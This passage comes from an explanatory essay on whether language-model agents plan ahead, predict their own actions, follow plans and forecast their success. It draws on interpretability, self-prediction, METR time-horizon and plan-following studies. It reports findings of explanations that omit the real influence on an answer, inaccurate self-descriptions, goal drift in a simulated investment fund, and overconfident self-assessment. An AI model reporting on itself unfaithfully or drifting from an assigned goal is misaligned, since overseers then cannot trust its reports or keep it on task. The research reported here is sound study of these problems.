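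These methods test different things. Suppose a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "fright". If a researcher can read the word "night" from the model's internal state, the state contains information about the ending, but the model may not use it. If changing that state changes the ending, the model uses the information but may be unable to report it. If the model correctly predicts that its line will end in "night", it may be making the same guess from the first line that anyone would.

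### Reading later words from the model's internal state

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises the list through dozens of layers. The model uses the final version to compute the probabilities for the next token. It can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so a hidden state can hold information that the model uses only later in the text.

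To test whether a hidden state contains information about later tokens, researchers train a probe, a small program that learns to guess a later token from that state. Probes often succeed, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn against treating this as evidence of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict later numbers from the model's current hidden state. But the model needs no plan to write them, and anyone who had seen the sequence could predict them equally well.

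*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests two explanations of why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what it needs for the next token, which happens to be useful later too.

The test relies on how models learn. Let ℓⱼ be the model's error at position *j*, and let θᵢ be its parameters (its adjustable numbers) as it uses them at position *i*. Ordinary training adjusts θᵢ to reduce the error at position *i* and at every later position, following the sum

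∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …

Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" models using only the first term. A myopic model can still use earlier hidden states, but its training never rewards it for storing information in them for later use.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the model reads a series of random numbers. At some positions it must repeat the current number, and at others it must add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers *x*. It does best if it calculates each sine when the number arrives, although it can't use the result until later. When the task required the sum 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Models can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens if a task requires it.

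Ordinary English seems to require much less preparation. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the error was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version given only the latest token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, a later model, what the model computed for later use contributed less to a probe's predictions than what it computed for the next token. This supports the view that breadcrumbs are the main reason probes work.

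How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from artificial grammars held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held a good deal of information about more distant steps.

Breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones, are evidence only that text has regularities, and an outside observer could learn those too. Pre-caching, in which a model computes features now because later tokens will need them, is real preparation, but it need not involve self-prediction. A model can compute a value such as a sine and store it for later use without representing what it will write.

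### Rhymes chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a model forms a plan. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate much of Haiku's internal computation. This second network has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular word.

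In their main example, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle to lead up to it. They also tried suppressing the features for both words and strengthening one for "green" at different points in the text, but this affected the ending only at the line break.

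They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, Haiku normally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence of a plan, since Haiku has a candidate ending in advance and fits the rest of the line to it. In Bratman's theory, a settled plan guides further thinking similarly. It is weaker evidence of self-prediction. Hanna and Ameisen note that such features seem to represent the word itself, whether or not the model is planning to write it. The experiment doesn't show that Haiku represents "rabbit" as a word *it* will write, so this is not explicit self-prediction. Haiku may use the feature only to write the line, even though a researcher can use it to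 forecast the line.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the other poems, or the second network may have missed the relevant features. The researchers present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### How general this planning is

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter test. By their definition, a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that allow it to follow. They applied the test to five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

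One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" before "accountant", a model has to use information about the noun one word early. The largest model usually wrote "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made models more likely to get "an" wrong, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors. In a similar task, some smaller models worked out the right number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

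The same models planned much less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than those in the original line. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning, then retrieve the required sound from the earlier text as they neared the end.

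Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning universal. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for two rhyme sounds and added it to the state at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. They also deleted the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked the model to finish what was left. All the models still produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have favoured it.

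Both findings can be correct if models usually fit only the last few words to the rhyme. In one model that Maar and colleagues examined in detail, the two components that carry the rhyme forward mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also occasionally found features that set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Where researchers intervene also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied hidden states from one prompt into another. For example, they copied the state from a line ending in "fear" into the same line ending in "fright" instead, then checked whether the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that followed the copied rhyme.

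| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Copying the state at the last word is almost the same as changing the word. The model can attend to that word whenever it generates the rhyme, so a high figure in that column doesn't show that the model selected a rhyme early. Only the largest Gemma 3 model relied on information at the line break, as Haiku did. Probes could read the rhyme there in the largest model of each of the three families, so some of these models clearly had information they didn't use.

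Size alone doesn't produce this kind of planning, since the 70-billion-parameter model in the table lacks it. Even the Gemma result may involve a required sound rather than a chosen word. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, which may plan further ahead.

### Asking a model what it would do

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can report their later output, which the experiments on rhyme did not test. It asked models hypothetical questions about their own answers. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its response to the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". If it would complete that prompt with "Fuji" in a separate conversation, the correct answer is "u". Other questions asked whether it would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.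 The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples, to find out whether they could predict a model's behaviour as well as it could itself.

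| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B would give in to pressure to change an answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but much worse at predicting Llama's answers than Llama itself was, and giving it more examples didn't close the gap. The trained models also gave fairly accurate probabilities for their possible answers, although their training had included only the most likely answer each time.

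In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The running-average robot, by contrast, could not have adjusted its predictions without making new trips.

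Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property in question. If so, it predicts what it would say by working out what to say, which resembles the transparency that Liu and Price describe. This would also explain why the forecasts keep up with changes in behaviour, but they did not test this mechanism directly.

The results for short answers are evidence of explicit self-prediction, because the model answers questions about its own output correctly more often than an outside observer does. They don't show that the model uses such predictions when it isn't asked for them. Llama was no better than an outside observer at predicting whether it would give in to pressure, so an observer could learn the same regularity in that case.

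### Self-knowledge or similarity

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a serious objection to the comparison between models. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly because the two were trained differently. A fairer comparison would be with a model almost identical to Llama. The paper makes such comparisons for grammar judgements and word prediction. It finds that a model's stated judgements predict its own internal probabilities no better than they predict those of a near-identical model.

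*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that a model does predict itself better than other models do, because it shares all its learned concepts with itself, but that this doesn't require any awareness of its own processing. Whether a forecast comes from similarity or awareness may not matter much for a planning agent, because an accurate forecast is useful either way, as the robot's log was.

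Later comparisons have given mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Training helped a great deal, but each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer was a better guide to its other answers than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. This held even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so similarity could also explain this result.

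*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. A model's own answers scored 0.24 for how well they tracked its behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35 for tracking the same behaviour. Asking a model how "capable AI agents in general" would act worked just as well as asking it about itself, and larger models were no more accurate. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave rather than a model of themselves. Hájek argued that an agent often has better evidence about its choices than an onlooker does, but these models did not seem to use any such evidence.

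Even a model's accurate report of how it makes decisions may not come from observing them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making choices, then asked them to report the weights. Other models could not guess the weights, so common sense was not enough to infer them. But training may have stored facts about these preferences, which the models could retrieve without observing how they chose. The reports also describe a lasting tendency rather than a particular later act.

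A model can also give a correct answer without accurately reporting how it reached it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its features showed that it had computed a rough total and the last digit separately, then combined them.

### Behaviour over many steps

A planning agent usually needs to predict more than its next few words. The software agent considering a thorough rewrite may have to predict whether it will run the tests a hundred steps later. Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict their own behaviour over much shorter spans. Even after training, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the name of a story's main character, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. We would expect this if the models simulate their answers internally,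 because the computation for a single token is too small to simulate a long response.

A tool-using agent's later actions are also hard to predict because they depend on results it hasn't seen. If it could predict each of 50 steps with 95 per cent accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right only about 8 per cent of the time. But it doesn't have to predict every action, and it might still be right about whether it will run the tests. It could also write out a simulation or run a copy of itself on an imagined case, neither of which Binder and colleagues allowed.

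Some evidence suggests that models choose an answer well before they write it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option in every worked example came first. Models then favoured the first option in a new question, but their explanations usually gave other reasons and left out the influence of the examples. Maar and colleagues think the model must have chosen the answer before it wrote its reasoning. That would be a plan spanning many sentences, but the examples could instead have biased each step of the reasoning separately.

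Agents seem to make little use of such foresight when they choose actions. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studied language-model agents in settings where every action had a known result. The agents tended to pick whatever looked best at the current step, and their early mistakes were hard to undo. They did better when they were made to look ahead explicitly and use the value of later outcomes to evaluate the current choice. An 8-billion-parameter model using this method often beat GPT-4o reasoning one step at a time. If the agents had already been using good predictions of their later steps, the method should have helped less. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early signs of confidence are a poor guide to how a long run will end.

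Training may partly explain this. Hanna and Ameisen note that a model learning from existing text always sees the correct earlier words, even if it would have written different ones, so it never has to continue from its own poor preparation. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, and they suggest that this could encourage more planning. *Strangers to Themselves* found that training a model on records of its behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the records were partly out of date by the time training ended.

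## Whether language-model agents keep to their plans

Belief-desire-intention software has a mechanism that makes it act on a stored plan, but a language-model agent usually does not. After writing "I will run the tests at the end", the agent does not need to predict whether it will run them only if it reliably carries out its plans.

### Measuring plan-following

Suppose a coding agent plans to find a bug, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code and then test the patch. It may carry out every step as stated. It may skip writing the first test because the bug report already contains one, which is a justified revision, or for no reason anyone can find, which is an unexplained departure. It may also write the test incorrectly, which is keeping to the plan but executing it badly.

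Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measure how closely a run follows a plan with three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the planned steps that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of planned steps that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of steps in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of steps in the plan, divided by the number of different steps in the plan and the run together.

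The overall score is (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). If the agent skips the first test and runs some old tests that the plan doesn't mention, its coverage and order are both 3/4 and its fidelity is 4/5, so its overall score is 0.77. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent had a good reason to depart from the plan.

### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent carries out each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. More generally, let *p* be its accuracy on each step, and suppose that one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is then about

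H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

By this formula, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent the figure rises to 693 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model needed no knowledge beyond the list and made no plan, because each word determined its next step. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

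Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When those answers were all correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect in this condition. But the more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes every model made, including the largest.

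Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Self-AIXI also treats its past actions as evidence about its policy, but it uses that evidence only to predict its actions, whereas these models seem to act on it.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped models complete many steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six numbers with 80 per cent accuracy. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If accuracy is the same at every step, GPT-5's result requires about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step.

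Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, which may allow several correct routes and a chance to undo mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 48 per cent of failures on ALFWorld's household chores, 33 per cent in a simulated online shop and 20 per cent on a set of questions for general assistants. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such runs were correct.

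### The length of task that agents complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on longer and more varied work. It times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then estimates the length of task that an agent would complete half the time, called the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data as of October 2026. The last column shows what the 80 per cent horizon would be if agents made fatal errors at a constant rate. By the formula above, it would be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon.

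| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

The real 80 per cent horizons are much shorter than a constant error rate implies. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate would therefore be a poor forecast for any particular task.

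METR warns that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty in human time, not how long an agent can work alone. The humans it times are new to the project, and its tasks are unusually tidy, with success criteria that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier work. The estimates are rough, ranging from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

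*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update that METR's researchers published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and agents did worse where they needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

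Other analysts have questioned how to interpret the time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of growth hardly changes under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter tasks in real research work.

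Time horizons also measure only whether agents finish tasks, so an agent that abandons its plan and succeeds another way counts as a success. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons partly to agents adapting better to their mistakes, which may require changing the plan. Longer horizons are therefore weak evidence that agents do what they planned.

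### Concluding one thing and doing another

An agent can also fail to follow a plan it has just made. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons it has tried less often. The model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest score.

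The model's written calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases, and in 58 per cent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64 per cent in the paper's introduction). Like the delivery robot at the dock, the model could work out the best action and still take another, so anyone who predicted its next action from its stated reasoning would usually have been wrong.

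Reinforcement learning reduced the gap in smaller versions of Gemma 2. The 27-billion-parameter version came close to the ideal result when it had to try every button once at the start, so its main problem was too little exploration. Gemma 2 is old and small by the standards of 2026, and Schmied and colleagues did not test the leading models of their own time.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

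Over a longer run, an agent may drift from its plan's goal. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and emails that encouraged them to pursue the other goal but didn't order them to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its original goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

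All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But when the newer models took over a fund that the older GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued in the same direction. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5-mini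 and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

In a related test, models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. As with Sinha and colleagues' running totals, a bad record made further bad behaviour more likely, although here another model had produced the record. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the whole budget included shares it already held.

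### Following a plan while repairing software

Liu and colleagues measured plan-following directly in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. Most of the runs involved 497 real bug reports and requests from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The standard instructions gave the agent a four-step plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and test the patch. Liu and colleagues also ran the agent with no plan, with steps removed or added, and with the steps in a different order.

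Each model had tendencies that conflicted with the plan. Devstral-small, a small coding model, nearly always carried out all four steps in order, though it added others. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 often skipped the test that reproduces the bug. Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models usually just found the faulty code and patched it.

Devstral-small appeared to follow its plan partly because the plan matched what it usually did. When Liu and colleagues told it to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. Its average order score on the issues it solved was 0.75, which is the score an agent gets for swapping those two steps. In this case, its past behaviour predicted its actions better than its plan did. On 31 harder problems from a second benchmark, compliance fell by an average of 13 per cent across the four models.

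These agents were following a designer's plan, and a plan an agent made itself might better fit the way it usually acts. Also, none of the four models was among the strongest of 2026.

### Whether rereading the plan helps

In the standard setup, the plan appears once, at the start of the text. The model can still refer to it later, but by then the plan competes for the model's attention with file contents, error messages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore tried repeating the plan every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, the other three models' compliance scores hardly changed, and all four solved more problems. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped agents from pursuing side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders, which a score based on broad steps could easily miss.

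In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models did better when they could see only their most recent turns, because this hid many of their past mistakes. Asking them to recheck their running total at every turn gave mixed results, and some made new errors while checking. Reminding an agent of a sound plan seems safer than having it reread a flawed record. But the surrounding software supplied the reminders in Liu and colleagues' study, so the study doesn't show that an agent would consult a written plan at the right moments by itself.

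Even with reminders, the share of planned steps that agents carried out varied widely:

| Model | Coverage on problems it solved | Coverage on problems it failed to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

Suppose an agent starts a risky rewrite because it plans to test the result. Relying on this plan gains 1 if the agent runs the test and loses 3 if it doesn't, so the agent should rely on the plan only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to run the test. If coverage is a fair guide to that chance, Devstral-small could rely on its plan without forecasting whether it will run the test, but GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 would need to know which steps they tend to skip.

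### When departing from the plan was an improvement

Liu and colleagues did not judge every departure from the plan individually, but their comparisons give some idea of how often the plan hindered the model. All four models solved fewer problems without a plan. Even so, in 96 of the 1,988 combinations of model and problem, about 5 per cent, the model succeeded only without the plan.

Many of these were probably luck, because agents often get different results on the same problem. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept the 1,319 combinations that came out the same way each time. The model consistently failed with the plan and succeeded without it in only 31 of them (2.4 per cent). In the failed runs, it had typically written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy the test. Some of these successes may also be due to models having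 seen the solutions in training.

Among runs that had the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed it significantly more closely when they succeeded than when they failed, while the other two models showed no significant difference. This doesn't prove that departing from the plan caused the failures, since a hard problem can keep an agent from reaching the last step. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped the reproducing test on easier problems, where the report was likely to contain what it needed, so many of its departures look like justified revisions.

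Departing from a plan is more likely to help when the plan is bad. Liu and colleagues found that a plan missing an important step could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan omitted the final tests, because it relied on them to catch faulty patches. An agent given such a plan would have done better to run the tests anyway.

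## The planning fallacy and agents' estimates of their own success

An agent that always runs the tests it planned can still be wrong about whether its patch will pass them. A coding agent considering a rewrite of a faulty module may want to forecast whether it will finish the rewrite, whether the rewrite will work, and how long it will take. Only the first of these is a prediction of the agent's own actions. Success and duration also depend on the code and the speed of the machine.

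Under the crowding-out thesis, agents can forecast whether they would succeed at something if they tried, and how long it would take. The remaining doubt is whether these forecasts are accurate enough to be worth using.

### Late theses

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier deadlines. In their view, people forecast from the details of the current case and neglect how similar cases turned out.

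In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses to predict when they would hand them in.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Forecast if everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 |
| Realistic forecast | 33.9 |
| Forecast if everything went as badly as it possibly could | 48.6 |
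| Actual time | 55.5 |

Fewer than a third of the students finished by their realistic date, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate. To estimate these dates, students had to predict both how much work was left and how often they would do it. A student may be right that her last chapters need 20 days of work and still finish late because she works only every third day. She has then made the same kind of mistake as the gym members who overestimated their attendance.

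In further experiments, Buehler and his colleagues asked students to think aloud while they made forecasts. The students mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned earlier assignments. When they explained why they had been late before, they tended to blame unusual events, such as a computer breaking down. People who forecast for somebody else, however, tended to overestimate how long the work would take.

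Remembering past assignments didn't help by itself. Students' forecasts stopped being too optimistic only when they also had to describe how the current assignment might go if it went like the earlier ones. In *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events* (2005), Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argue instead that people do consult their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, a written log of how long tasks took should help more than reflection.

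### Forecasting from similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to start from the average outcome of similar cases and move towards one's own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved informative. If *m* is the average for similar cases, *e* the person's own estimate, and *r* the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes, the corrected forecast is

*m* + *r* × (*e* − *m*)

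For example, a student might expect to need 34 days when similar students needed an average of 55.5. If *r* is 0.4, her corrected forecast is 55.5 + 0.4 × (34 − 55.5), or about 47 days.

That is much better, but if every student made the same correction, the average forecast would still be almost nine days too early. The formula reduces the influence of each student's own estimate but doesn't remove the optimism that all the estimates share. To remove it, forecasters need a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

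People may also know how similar projects turned out and ignore it. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member was an expert on such projects, but his forecast was as short as everyone else's. When someone asked him about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

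### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A 2025 METR trial separates duration from conduct better than the theses do, because it measured time spent working. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues report it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task.

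For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected on average to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed it had taken 80. It had actually taken 119 minutes, so the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. Their estimates barely improved after they had done the work, perhaps because no developer saw the same task done both ways.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, February 2026) reports a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The slowdown may have ended as the tools improved, but METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The finding that developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed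 by some 40 percentage points still stands.

### What an overconfident forecast costs

A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. An agent that is well calibrated about its own success, for example, succeeds at 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gave a 70 per cent chance of success. The overconfidence gap, a cruder measure, is the average predicted probability of success minus the actual success rate.

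Suppose an agent gains 10 if it takes on a task and succeeds, loses 5 if it fails, and gets nothing if it declines. If its chance of success is *p*, accepting is worth

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

which is positive when *p* is above one third. At 77 per cent the task looks worth 6.55, but at 22 per cent it is worth −1.7. Both percentages come from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, who found that Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished patches a 77 per cent chance of being correct when 22 per cent were.

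When an agent decides whether to accept a task, the size of its overestimate matters less than whether the error moves its forecast across the threshold for accepting. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated that its patches had a 73 per cent chance of success, but they succeeded 35 per cent of the time. It would have valued the average task at 5.95 instead of 0.25, but accepting would still have been right because the correct value was positive.

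Calibration is also not enough for good decisions. A forecaster that gave every task a 22 per cent chance of success would have no overconfidence gap, but it would decline every task and score 0. One that could tell in advance which tasks would succeed would accept only those and average 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 per task. Researchers call this ability discrimination. They usually measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

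Language models seem to act on their forecasts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices roughly maximized expected utility, given the probabilities of success they stated. Their main error was overestimating those probabilities.

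### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. Before the attempt it saw only the task and the code, during the attempt it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another condition, the researchers instructed it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

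| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Every average estimate was too high except Claude's at the three-quarter mark. Confidence fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, so the fall is not good evidence of growing insight. An agent that gave up whenever its estimate dropped would have abandoned successful runs as well as failing ones.

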